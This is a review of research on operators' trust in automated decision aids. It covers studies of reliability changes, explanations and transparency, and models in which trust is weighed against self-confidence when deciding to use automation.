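Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, changed the aid's accuracy during the experiment. Participants played geologists who sorted soil samples by colour. On each trial they saw the aid's recommendation and then, for 1.2 seconds, a pattern of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and decided which colour was more common. They completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50 and rated their trust every ten trials. For 53 people, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent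 in steps of ten points. For another 45, it fell from 100 to 50 per cent. All participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place, but they got no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right.

In the group whose aid got worse, trust stayed high at first and then declined, as one would expect from inertia. In the group whose aid got better, trust also declined, and it was still low in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes.

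Neither model predicts this. Both groups received 225 correct recommendations out of 300, so the beta model would give them the same final trust if they had started with the same trust. With the invented values above, it predicts that trust in the improving aid would drop to 0.29 after the first block and climb to 0.50 by the end. Lee and Moray's equation gives most weight to recent trials, so it would predict a quicker recovery.

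The second experiment repeated the procedure with 49 new people and an aid that began at 70 per cent accurate, improved by ten points per block, and stayed at 100 per cent for the last three blocks. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is accurate enough, and suggest a threshold of about 70 per cent. They take that figure from an earlier meta-analysis. Yang and colleagues report that it found automation tends to improve performance above that level and may harm it below.

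The two experiments do not establish a threshold at 70 per cent. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the 50 and 70 per cent starts, and they recruited more of the later group through social media. That group also used an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time overall, compared with 75 per cent for the other group. A bad first impression cannot be the whole explanation, because during the first block people trusted the 70 per cent aid less than the other group trusted the 50 per cent aid. The safer conclusion is that two people can trust the same flawless aid to different degrees because of their earlier experiences.

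As the aid improved, the people who lost trust in it also gave more accurate answers. This suggests that they still followed it on at least some trials, perhaps when they had no idea of the colour themselves. Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure reliance directly, so they could not tell how often this happened.

### Actual and perceived accuracy

An operator can respond only to the accuracy she perceives. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor cites earlier research in which perceived accuracy and trust were key factors in whether people develop a relationship with automation. Yang and colleagues' participants could work out after every trial whether the aid had been right, but Rittenberg and colleagues' participants had no such feedback and could only compare the aid's recommendation with what they thought they had seen.

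That comparison can make a good aid look mediocre. Suppose an operator working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent of the aid's. In a choice between two colours, she and the aid agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the aid's accuracy is a, they agree in 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) of cases.

| Aid's accuracy | How often the aid agrees with this operator |
|---|---|
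| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% |

An operator who is right 70 per cent of the time will disagree with a perfect aid on three decisions in ten. If she counts each disagreement as the aid's mistake, she will underestimate its accuracy, and the better the aid is, the more she will underestimate it. She will also barely notice an improvement, because raising the aid's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent raises its agreement with her only from 50 to 70 per cent. For an operator who is right 95 per cent of the time, the same improvement would raise agreement from 50 to 95 per cent.

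This may explain why Rittenberg and colleagues also found that trust followed the aid's accuracy more closely when people were more confident in their own ability. They suggest that confident people felt better able to judge the aid. If confidence went with skill, these people may actually have been better judges. But poor perception cannot explain why trust in the improving aid kept falling, because even a weak signal of improvement should have raised trust slightly. The 2025 study *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* examines the missing factor, feedback, and how it affects trust in an aid whose accuracy changes.

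How good an aid seems also depends on which cases it gets wrong. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) in which people lost more trust in an aid that failed on easy tasks than in one that failed on difficult tasks. If a baggage-screening aid overlooks a knife in plain view, the screener may well doubt that it would find one in a crowded suitcase. Her doubt is reasonable if the images that are hard for her are also hard for the aid. But a program can fail on an image that any person would find easy and still do very well on images that people get wrong.

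An operator is more likely to notice an aid's mistake when the case is easy. A baggage screener who sees a knife that the aid missed will overrule the aid and trust it less, even though the error did no harm. If she also misses the weapon, the bag goes through and her trust doesn't change. Two equally accurate aids can therefore earn quite different levels of trust, and the one whose errors are easier to notice may be safer for a careful operator.

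### Why lost trust is slow to return

Operators lose more trust after a wrong recommendation than they gain after a correct one, so trust takes longer to recover than to fall. At the average rates in Yang and colleagues' experiment, about three correct recommendations make up for one wrong one. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time usually gives at least three correct recommendations before its next error, but one that is right 70 per cent of the time usually doesn't.

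A long bad record damages trust more than a single error does, at least if people add up experience as in the beta model. With the invented values used earlier, an operator whose trust starts at 0.75 and who sees the aid fail in 25 of its first 50 cases ends with trust of 0.29. She would then need to see 200 correct recommendations in a row to return to 0.75. If a designer improves an aid after release, its first users may therefore take a long time to trust it again, while new users trust it almost at once. An operator who has given up on the aid may take longer still, because she no longer checks whether its recommendations are right.

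Trust can recover quickly early in a relationship. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a robot at nine points over two tasks. Trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the robot successfully delivered materials and fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. It rose to 65.6 when the robot showed a sad face and apologised, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. A success in the next task brought trust to 74.2, close to its earlier peak. Another failure then lowered it by 20 points, and another apology restored 38 per cent of that loss. Some of the recovery might have happened without an apology, but one would expect swings of this size from people with very little experience of the robot.

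Trust can depend on how a machine communicates as well as on its results. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people worked with a robot that held spoken conversations without a hidden human operator. Afterwards, people trusted a robot that responded to them more than a neutral one that merely reacted, as long as communication did not break down. Trust seemed to depend more on the quality and tone of the exchange than on whether the task succeeded. This finding probably matters little for alarms, which don't hold conversations, but it could matter a good deal for aids that talk.

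Operators also hear about an aid from one another. *TIP* (2023) extends the beta model to teams of people and robots. An operator compares a colleague's trust in a robot with her own and updates her totals, much as if she had seen some of the robot's successes or failures herself. If colleagues report their trust honestly, as the model assumes, an operator who has stopped using an aid can learn from them that it has improved.

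## How predictability and explanation affect trust

Models such as Guo and Yang's predict trust from how often an aid succeeds and fails. Operators also learn what an aid tends to do and, sometimes, why. A signaller who has noticed that the route-setting program always puts punctual trains ahead of late ones can predict when it will choose badly. She may well trust it more than a program that chooses badly just as often but in no pattern.

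### Muir's three stages

In 1994 Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust a machine much as they come to trust a partner. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) traces the idea to Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships in the 1980s. They proposed that people first trust a partner because they can predict his behaviour. As they get to know him, they conclude that he is dependable, and their trust no longer depends on particular things he has done. Finally, they have faith that he will support them in situations they have never faced together.

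Muir redefined the stages for machines and expected them to occur in the same order. The last column of the table paraphrases the questions that Lee later adapted from Muir's research and asked about a simulated pump.

| Stage | Meaning for a machine | Question about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | It acts consistently in a given situation | Can you predict its behaviour from moment to moment? |
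| Dependability | The operator can rely on the machine as a whole | Can you count on it to do its job? |
| Faith | It will cope with situations its record does not cover | Will it cope with other states of the plant in future? |

Muir combined these stages with the sociologist Bernard Barber's account of what people expect of those they trust. People expect the other party to be competent and to be responsible, meaning that it will put the trusting person's interests first when duty requires it. Barber's third expectation, that the natural and moral order will persist, matters little for a pump. Each expectation can rest on any of the three stages, so an operator might find a machine's competence predictable without yet having faith in it.

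### Muir and Moray's test

Muir and Moray tested the model in 1996 on a simulated pasteurisation plant like Lee and Moray's. They built errors into the pump and its display, and the operators rated their trust in the pump along with its competence, predictability and other qualities.

Trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component came to trust another function of the same component less, but their trust in a separate component did not change. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little as operators gained experience.

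Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Muir had expected the stages to come in a different order. Perhaps a new operator relies on faith because she has not watched the pump long enough to know whether it is consistent, but can assume that the engineers who built it for the plant made one that works.

Later experiments have not confirmed this order either. Lee rebuilt the simulation and trained 12 male students to run it, then dropped three who let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant. For the other nine, dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points she examined, accounting for 86 to 92 per cent of the variance, while faith accounted for 26 to 69 per cent. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern, apparently from the same experiment. *Does automation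 trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability came first in both, and predictability and faith became important later.

The wording of the questions may explain much of this. Counting on a pump to do its job is nearly the same as trusting it, so the two ratings should agree closely at any stage. The test of competence has a similar weakness. In eight of the nine versions of the plant that Lee's students ran, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did, contrary to Muir and Moray's result. But the question about responsibility asked whether the pump performed the task its designers meant it for, which is hard to tell apart from competence, and the two ratings correlated at 0.79.

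The method also doesn't quite fit the theory. Muir's model describes how one operator's reasons for trust change over time, whereas the regressions compare different operators at one moment. They test, for example, whether operators who rate the pump higher on faith also trust it more. If all the operators had the same faith in the pump, faith would predict none of the differences in their trust, even if they all based their trust on it.

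### Consistent and erratic errors

Predictability may still affect trust, even if it isn't the first stage in how trust forms. In Lee's replication, the display of the pump's flow rate was accurate in some plants, 10 per cent too high in others, and wrong by a randomly varying amount in the rest. Average trust in the pump was 83 out of 100 with the accurate display, 79 with the constant error and 75 with the random error. Only the difference between the accurate display and the random error was statistically significant.

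An operator can learn a constant error and correct for it. If the display always reads 10 per cent high, a reading of 110 means 100. Suppose a display's error has a fixed part b and a random part with a standard deviation of s. A new operator faces a typical (root-mean-square) error of √(b² + s²). Once she has learned b and subtracts it, the typical error falls to s. A display with b = 10 and s = 0 therefore starts with twice the typical error of one with b = 0 and s = 5, but experience can remove all of the first display's error and none of the second's.

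A consistent error can do less damage to trust than an erratic one of similar size, but only if the operator can compensate for it. A large error can still do harm even when it is consistent. When Lee put the errors in the pump itself, trust averaged 80 with an exact pump, 76 with one that always ran 10 per cent too fast, and 80 with one whose flow varied randomly, usually by about 2 per cent. These differences could be due to chance. But the students scored significantly worse at running the plant with the constant error than with the random one (91 against 95 per cent). The constant error was much larger, and students who left the pump on automatic could not correct it by asking for a slower flow.

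A known weakness in a decision aid is the equivalent of a constant error. If the route-setting program always mishandles late freight trains, the signaller can route those trains herself and leave the rest to the program. If the same number of errors were spread across all kinds of train, she would have to check every route or accept the errors.

### Performance, process and purpose

An operator can discover an aid's weakness by watching it for long enough or by being told how it works. Lee and See, following Lee and Moray's 1992 work, distinguish three kinds of evidence that can support trust. Performance is what the aid does and has done, including how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A signaller who has watched the program route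 trains for a month has evidence of performance. If she knows that it compares trains with the timetable, she has evidence of process. If she knows that its designers meant it for normal traffic, and not for a day when half the line is closed, she has evidence of purpose.

Performance, process and purpose correspond roughly to predictability, dependability and faith, but operators need not learn about them in that order. A signaller may learn the program's purpose in training years before she understands its process. Operators also infer one kind of evidence from another. They may take good results as a sign of a sound method, or get some idea of how well the aid will perform from what its designers intended. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences don't match what operators observe.

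Lee and See also argue that trust with a single basis is fragile. Suppose one signaller trusts the program only because it has performed well for a month. If it performs badly one evening, she loses her only reason to trust it. A colleague who knows that the program has no information about passengers' connections can attribute the bad evening to that, and go on trusting it where connections don't matter. Lee and See base this argument largely on research on trust between people, though Balfe, Sharples and Wilson later found that understanding mattered most to working signallers' trust.

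### Telling people why an aid errs

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, tested whether people forgive an aid's errors if they know the cause. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, and an aid gave its own verdict on each. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even an aid that performed well, unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

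Dzindolet and colleagues reported that explaining why the aid might err raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted. An operator might be told, for example, that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person. This is equally true of an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 90 per cent of the time, so it doesn't help her tell which she is using. If she had judged a good aid too harshly after a few errors, the explanation brings her trust closer to what the aid can do, but it also gives her a reason to excuse the errors of a poor aid.

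*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2023) cites this research for the finding that people rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. An explanation can therefore separately affect the trust people report, their reliance, and their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

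### Two experiments with snowfall forecasts

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 students, that measured trust, reliance and correct decisions. The students had to decide whether to close a school the next day, and the right decision was to close it if at least six inches of snow fell. A forecasting service predicted the snowfall, and following its predictions led to the right decision 70 per cent of the time in some groups and 90 per cent in others. Each student worked through ten forecasts with raw weather data and ten without. The data included the temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map of the storm, the school and the wind direction. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6 before each decision, after learning its outcome, and at the end of each set of ten.

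In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had turned out differently. In the second, the data agreed with the actual snowfall, as if the service had miscalculated from good data. A careful student could use the data to catch an error only in the second experiment.

| Effect of showing the raw data | First experiment: data match the forecast | Second experiment: data match the snowfall |
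|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | Higher | Higher |
| Trust at the end of the set | No detectable change | Higher, but only with the 70% forecaster |
| Reliance on the forecast | No detectable change | Lower, mainly with the 70% forecaster |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No detectable change |

In the second experiment, students reported more trust in the forecasts but followed them less. Short suggests that they may actually have trusted the raw data more and the forecast less. That would explain both results, because students asked how much they trust a forecast may be rating everything on the screen. About four in five students preferred the forecasts that came with the data, and more than half thought those forecasts were more accurate, though they were not.

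The loss of accuracy in the first experiment is uncertain evidence against useless explanations, because the data may not have caused it. Short used different forecasts in the sets with and without data, and students were especially inclined to go against a forecast of exactly six inches. A student could have ignored the data, kept the school open whenever the forecast was exactly six inches, and followed every other forecast. With the 90 per cent forecaster, she would have made nine correct decisions out of ten in the set without data and seven in the set with data. With the 70 per cent forecaster, she would have made eight and seven. Short also cites a 2022 review in which no study had found that more transparency significantly reduced accuracy, another reason for caution.

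The same problem could have hidden a benefit in the second experiment. If the sets with data were harder and students did equally well on them, the data must have helped. The way students overruled the 70 per cent forecaster also hints at a benefit. If they had overruled it at random, every ten more overrulings would, on average, have lost seven correct decisions and gained three, a net loss of four. They overruled more often with no detectable loss of accuracy, so they may have had some sense of which forecasts were wrong. But a loss of that size would be hard to detect, and students did no better than the forecaster alone.

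The students might have done better with clearer data. Two signs of heavy snow meant four to six inches and three meant six to eight, but Short did not tell the students this, and several said the data confused them. Even a student who had worked out what the signs meant could not have decided from two signs whether the snow would reach six inches. The second experiment therefore gave students data that could in principle reveal errors, but that most of them would have struggled to use.

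### Explanations from AI aids

Studies of transparency show more favourable results on average than Short's. She reports a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency increased trust (an effect size of 0.81) and reliance (0.45) and reduced errors (−0.99). Transparency increased reliance more when the automation failed than in routine work (0.92 against 0.22) and reduced errors less (−0.44 against −1.02). Designers do not want transparency to make operators rely more on a failing aid, although the average error rate still fell.

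In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharowski (2024) calls the evidence that explanations increase trust in AI inconclusive, and argues that they should increase it only when the AI deserves it. The evidence is unclear partly because researchers count different things as trust. Scharowski and colleagues contrast two 2019 experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a program that highlighted relevant passages or showed similar examples. People made better decisions and followed the program more often. Lai and Tan reported this as increased trust, although they had measured reliance. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm and asked them about trust. People understood the algorithm better but did not trust it more.

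Scharowski and colleagues measured trust and reliance separately. They asked people recruited online to imagine subletting six flats, and analysed answers from 380 participants. For each flat, participants proposed a rent, received a recommendation from what the researchers described as an AI, and then set a final rent. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw which features of the flat had mattered most. A third also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the flat would have had to differ for the recommendation to change.

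The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the recommendation:

(final rent − first rent) / (recommended rent − first rent)

Someone who first estimates a rent of $1,000, sees a recommendation of $1,170 and settles on $1,085 has moved halfway towards the recommendation and scores 0.5. When the AI recommended a higher rent, all three groups averaged between 0.67 and 0.69. When it recommended a lower rent, the average was 0.69 for the group given no explanation, 0.73 for the group shown the important features and 0.78 for the group shown a counterfactual. Only the counterfactual made a significant difference, and the researchers found this after splitting the data by the direction of the advice, so the result needs to be replicated. Trust scores on a questionnaire were nearly identical across the groups, between 4.95 and 5.10 out of 7.

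Nobody in this experiment could have told right advice from wrong, because the researchers deliberately gave the flats no true price. The "AI" was a program that raised or lowered each person's first figure by a random 10 to 20 per cent. Any extra weight people gave the advice because of an explanation was therefore unjustified. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers need cases with known answers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed a two-dimensional measure of appropriate reliance for this purpose in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and used it to study explanations with 200 people.

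### Checking the answer

An explanation helps an operator tell right advice from wrong when she can use it to check the answer. The explanation must look different when the aid is wrong, and she must be able to notice the difference. For example, a counterfactual explanation of a flat's recommended rent might be that a second bathroom would have raised it by $100. She can't tell whether that is right unless she already knows what a bathroom is worth. A highlighted passage in a hotel review is easier to use because she can read it and judge whether it sounds fake, which may be why Lai and Tan's participants did better.

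An operator who checks an aid's advice against raw data can make more correct decisions than the aid would alone. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 70 of 100 cases. The raw data conflict with the advice in 80 per cent of the cases where it is wrong and in 10 per cent of those where it is right (invented values). If the operator overrules the aid whenever the two conflict, she corrects 24 of the 30 errors and spoils 7 of the 70 right answers, which leaves her with 87 correct decisions.

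| Correct decisions in 100 cases | 70% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 70 | 90 |
| Overrule it when the data conflict | 87 | 89 |
| Overrule it when the data conflict, but the data always match the advice | 70 | 90 |

In general, if the aid's accuracy is a, and the data conflict with a share u of its wrong answers and a share v of its right ones, overruling it on every conflict helps only when u(1 − a) is greater than va. With these values, this requires an accuracy below about 89 per cent. The same data that help an operator correct a mediocre aid make results slightly worse with a very good one, because nearly all its answers are right and most of the conflicts are false alarms.

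An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024), which Short summarises, fits this reasoning. People planned missions for uncrewed vehicles with an aid that was right 65 or 90 per cent of the time and that gave either more or less information about the basis for its advice. Fuller information led to more correct decisions and less disuse with the less accurate aid, but not with the more accurate one. It also narrowed the gap in trust between the two aids. People who can catch a poor aid's errors have good reason to feel safer using it, but a researcher who sees only their trust ratings might conclude that they had not noticed how poor it was.

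## How trust and other factors lead to use of the aid

Two signallers who trust the route-setting program equally may use it differently because one is, or thinks she is, better at routing trains by hand. In 1994 Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, then use the automation if trust is higher and work by hand if self-confidence is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the confidence vs. trust hypothesis. On this view, operators may neglect a good alarm system because they overrate themselves, distrust the system, or both.

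If operators use an aid when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, a trust rating alone is a poor guide to reliance. An operator who rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 9 would work by hand, while one with ratings of 4 and 3 would use the aid. The rule also assumes that a point of trust equals a point of self-confidence, which the two rating scales don't guarantee.

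### Lee's model of controller use

John Lee studied the comparison in his 1992 dissertation, using the simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence and chose automatic or manual control for different parts of the plant. He described their choices with a time-series model. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the version that Lee and Moray published in 1994:

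U(t) = φ1U(t−1) + A1[T(t) − SC(t)] + A2B + a(t)

Here U(t) is the percentage of automatic control at time t, T is trust, SC is self-confidence, B is the operator's individual bias towards one kind of control, and a(t) is a random disturbance. The first term means that operators tend to keep doing what they were doing.

In one of Lee's experiments, a model of this kind accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. It also described operators' choices in the next experiment, where the faults were different.

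These figures are for the whole equation, and habit or bias alone could produce an equally good fit. Suppose an operator's use of a controller depends only on her previous use and on chance, with a φ1 of 0.8. Her previous use then accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance. Or suppose that half the operators use a controller 80 per cent of the time on average and the other half 20 per cent, and that each operator's use varies around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance between operators is 30², or 900, and the variance within them is 15², or 225. A model based only on each operator's average would therefore account for 900 of the total 1,125, or 80 per cent.

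Trust probably had some effect on use. Lee and Moray found that use of automatic control was strongly correlated with the difference between trust and self-confidence. Habit and bias may also partly reflect trust, since past use depends on past trust. Lee also found that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. But the percentages don't show how much an operator's use would change if her trust changed.

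### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, modelled how operators come to decide whether to rely on automation. In decision field theory, a person's preference for one option builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of decisions, each of which affects what the operator sees next.

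The model starts with beliefs. The operator has one belief about the aid's capability and another about her own capability by hand. Each belief B changes at every step n in one of two ways:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b1)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)], if she can observe the capability

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b0)[B(initial) − B(n−1)], if she cannot

C is the true capability. With a perfectly clear display, b1 is 1 and her belief moves all the way to what she has just observed. With a poor display, b1 is larger and her belief moves more slowly. When she has no information, her belief drifts back towards where it started, and a larger b0 slows the drift.

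Trust and self-confidence then follow these beliefs with some delay:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + s·BCA(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + s·BCM(n) + ε(n)

BCA is her belief about the automation and BCM her belief about manual control. The parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new information gets, and ε is random variation. Her preference for automatic control is the difference between the two attitudes:

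P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

The operator switches to automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ, and to manual control when P falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, she stays in her current mode. Two operators with the same trust and the same self-confidence can therefore behave differently if one was already using the aid and the other was not.

The table shows how self-confidence matters by comparing two operators who are both using an aid and trust it fully (1.0). One has a self-confidence of 0.3 and the other 0.6. A fault then cuts the aid's capability to 0.2. The calculation uses Gao and Lee's values for s (0.5) and θ (0.27) and, for simplicity, assumes a perfectly clear display, constant self-confidence and no random variation.

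| Updates since the fault became visible | Trust of both operators | Preference, self-confidence 0.3 | Preference, self-confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

At the third update, the more confident operator crosses the lower threshold and switches to manual control. The other operator trusts the aid no more than she does, but keeps using it. Even if the fault lasts indefinitely, his trust falls only towards 0.2 and his preference towards −0.1, which is not low enough to make him switch.

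Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a version of the plant in which faults affected either automatic or manual control. They simulated 100 operators, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in reliance across four conditions. They had chosen some parameter values to fit the data, so the result shows that the model can describe the data, not that it predicted them.

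Gao and Lee also tested the effect of changing one parameter in the condition where the model fit best (79 per cent). Without a threshold, the fit dropped to 6 per cent, because simulated operators kept switching while real ones usually stayed with one kind of control for a whole trial. With a threshold of about 0.7, it was 4 per cent, because the simulated operators never switched. But when they removed the delay in trust by setting s to 1, the fit was still 77 per cent. These data therefore strongly support a threshold for switching, but give almost no evidence that trust itself responds slowly.

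### When an operator cannot see that the aid has improved

In the same model, operators who switch an aid off can get stuck not using it, because they may no longer be able to see how well it works. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose quality the operator can always observe from automation whose quality can be observed only by using it. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even when she disregards it, but someone at a photocopier has to use the sorter to see how well it sorts pages.

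Suppose engineers fully repair the faulty aid just after the more confident operator in the example has switched to manual control. If she can still observe the aid, her trust rises from 0.3 to 0.65, 0.83 and 0.91, and she goes back to it at the third update. If she cannot, her belief starts near 0.2 and drifts slowly back towards its initial value of 1.0. With a b0 of 50, the middle value that Gao and Lee tried, she needs about 90 updates before she uses the aid again. An operator whose initial belief was only 0.8 would never go back, except through a random swing, because her preference could not rise above 0.2. What people hear about an aid before they use it may therefore determine whether they ever return to it after they stop.

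In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators used the two types of automation equally until the automation recovered from its faults. After that, operators who could see its quality went back to it sooner. Gao and Lee suggest this may explain why people in some experiments quickly resumed using automation after a failure, while trust in the plant's pump never fully recovered. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

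A signaller who has disabled the program at a junction cannot compare its choices with her own, because it does not show the route it would set next. A designer could solve this problem by showing the operator what the aid would have done.

Information about results may not be enough, however. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on how well they had done with the aid's help. Their trust depended on the aid's initial accuracy but did not follow later changes, falling whether the aid improved or got worse. Gao and Lee's model predicts that trust will move towards the aid's true capability if the operator can observe that capability. Perhaps these participants could not, because the feedback covered their joint performance with the aid without separating its contribution from their own.

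### Patton's three experiments

Patton tested whether people compare their trust in an aid with their self-confidence when they can choose whether to have the aid at all. In her first experiment, 150 students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full, while also matching four-letter package codes. An aid told them when to dispatch the truck and was right in 13 of 15 cases. After trying the job with and without the aid, they chose whether to use it for the next block of trials. They made this choice once with easy codes and once with codes that looked alike.

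The harder codes reduced correct matches from 93 to 81 per cent, and students also dispatched fewer trucks on time, but they were no more likely to use the aid. They did not report less self-confidence either, so the rule would not have predicted more use. Students who never chose the aid trusted it less and had more confidence in themselves than those who always chose it. Students who had first done the job by hand chose the aid more often than those who had started with it. The two groups did not differ in trust or self-confidence, so something else must explain this. Patton suggests that those who started by hand noticed more clearly how much the aid helped.

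In the second experiment, Patton varied the difficulty of the task. Fifty people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships was following them, with an aid that highlighted suspects. People were right 26 per cent of the time alone and 43 per cent with the aid. Use of the aid did not differ significantly across the four levels, but when Patton compared only the extremes, people used it more with 20 ships (63 per cent of trials) than with 5 (52 per cent). She chose that comparison after the overall test had found no significant difference, which weakens the result. The aid highlighted the right ship less often with 20 ships (62 per cent of the time) than with 5 (89 per cent), so people were not simply using it more when it was more accurate.

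The third experiment produced a clearer effect of difficulty. Patton analysed data from 86 people who did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Use of the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Trust minus self-confidence, in rating points | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

Patton wanted to find out whether people respond to how hard a task is or to how hard it seems. She gave one group 2 ships and the other 28, then gave both groups 15. She expected the contrast to change how hard 15 ships seemed, but it didn't. In a regression, self-confidence and the number of ships each predicted use of the aid, while trust, perceived difficulty and perceived workload did not. Patton still concludes that perceived workload influences use, because average workload ratings and average use rose together. That is weaker evidence than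 the regression, since the number of ships could have raised both.

In the third experiment as a whole, use of the aid correlated with trust at 0.12, with self-confidence at −0.28 and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.32. That difference accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance in use, far less than Lee's model did, but Patton's calculation did not include past use or individual bias. In all three experiments, people rated their trust and self-confidence after they had made at least some of their choices. Someone who has just declined the aid may well rate her self-confidence higher to justify that choice.

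Self-confidence was also only a rough guide to skill, correlating with unaided performance at 0.34. An operator can follow the rule perfectly and still make the wrong choice, because both estimates she compares may be wrong.

### Exceptions to the rule

The rule works less well when an operator can combine the aid's advice with her own judgement. Wiczorek and Meyer gave people an alarm to help them detect signals. Patton reports that participants who trusted the alarm less than they trusted themselves did not rely on their own judgement alone. A person looking for a signal can treat an alarm as extra evidence even if her own eyes are better, whereas a pump can have only one controller at a time.

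*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* provides some support for the rule with advice of this kind. People compared pairs of faces with the help of a recognition algorithm, and those who thought well of the algorithm gained more accuracy from it. The researchers regard this as consistent with the rule, but acknowledge that they asked about people's beliefs only at the end of that experiment and did not ask about trust itself.

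Using the difference between trust and self-confidence also gives the same score to operators who have high levels of both and operators who have low levels of both. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people with high levels of both tended to prefer more automation, which a difference of zero does not predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore built a probabilistic model that represents trust and self-confidence separately. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible states. The model treats these states as hidden and estimates them from people's behaviour and self-reports. At each step, the probability that trust will be high depends on current trust, current self-confidence, the automation's input and the person's recent performance, as does the probability that self-confidence will be high. A good score may therefore increase trust in the automation among people with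 low self-confidence but not among those with high self-confidence. The researchers fitted the model to data from 340 people playing a game with automated assistance, and found that simply comparing trust with self-confidence did not account for every combination of the two. The model describes each attitude coarsely, with only two levels, but it can represent patterns that a single difference between trust and self-confidence cannot.

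### Workload and time pressure

Most operators have other work to do, and Patton cites four studies in which people relied on an aid more as their tasks became more demanding. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the explanation that people often accept a flawed aid to save mental effort for other tasks.

Other studies found the opposite or no effect. Patton cites two in which people relied on the aid less as workload rose. In early experiments by Riley and by Harris and colleagues, difficulty did not affect whether people switched automation on, but the Harris experiment had only ten participants. Zhang and Yang found no effect of workload on trust or reliance, although busier people looked at the automated task less. Karpinsky and colleagues also found that busier people looked at the automated task less, but in their study these people trusted the automation less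 too. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) likewise found that trust in an automated adviser fell as workload rose.

Some of the conflict may come from counting different things as workload and reliance. Patton made a second task harder in her first experiment, which did not change people's choices, and made the aided task itself harder in the other two, which did. Chien and colleagues found that people under a heavier load trusted the aid more and showed more alert compliance but less non-alert reliance. Measuring only one of these behaviours would have led to the opposite conclusion about workload from measuring only the other.

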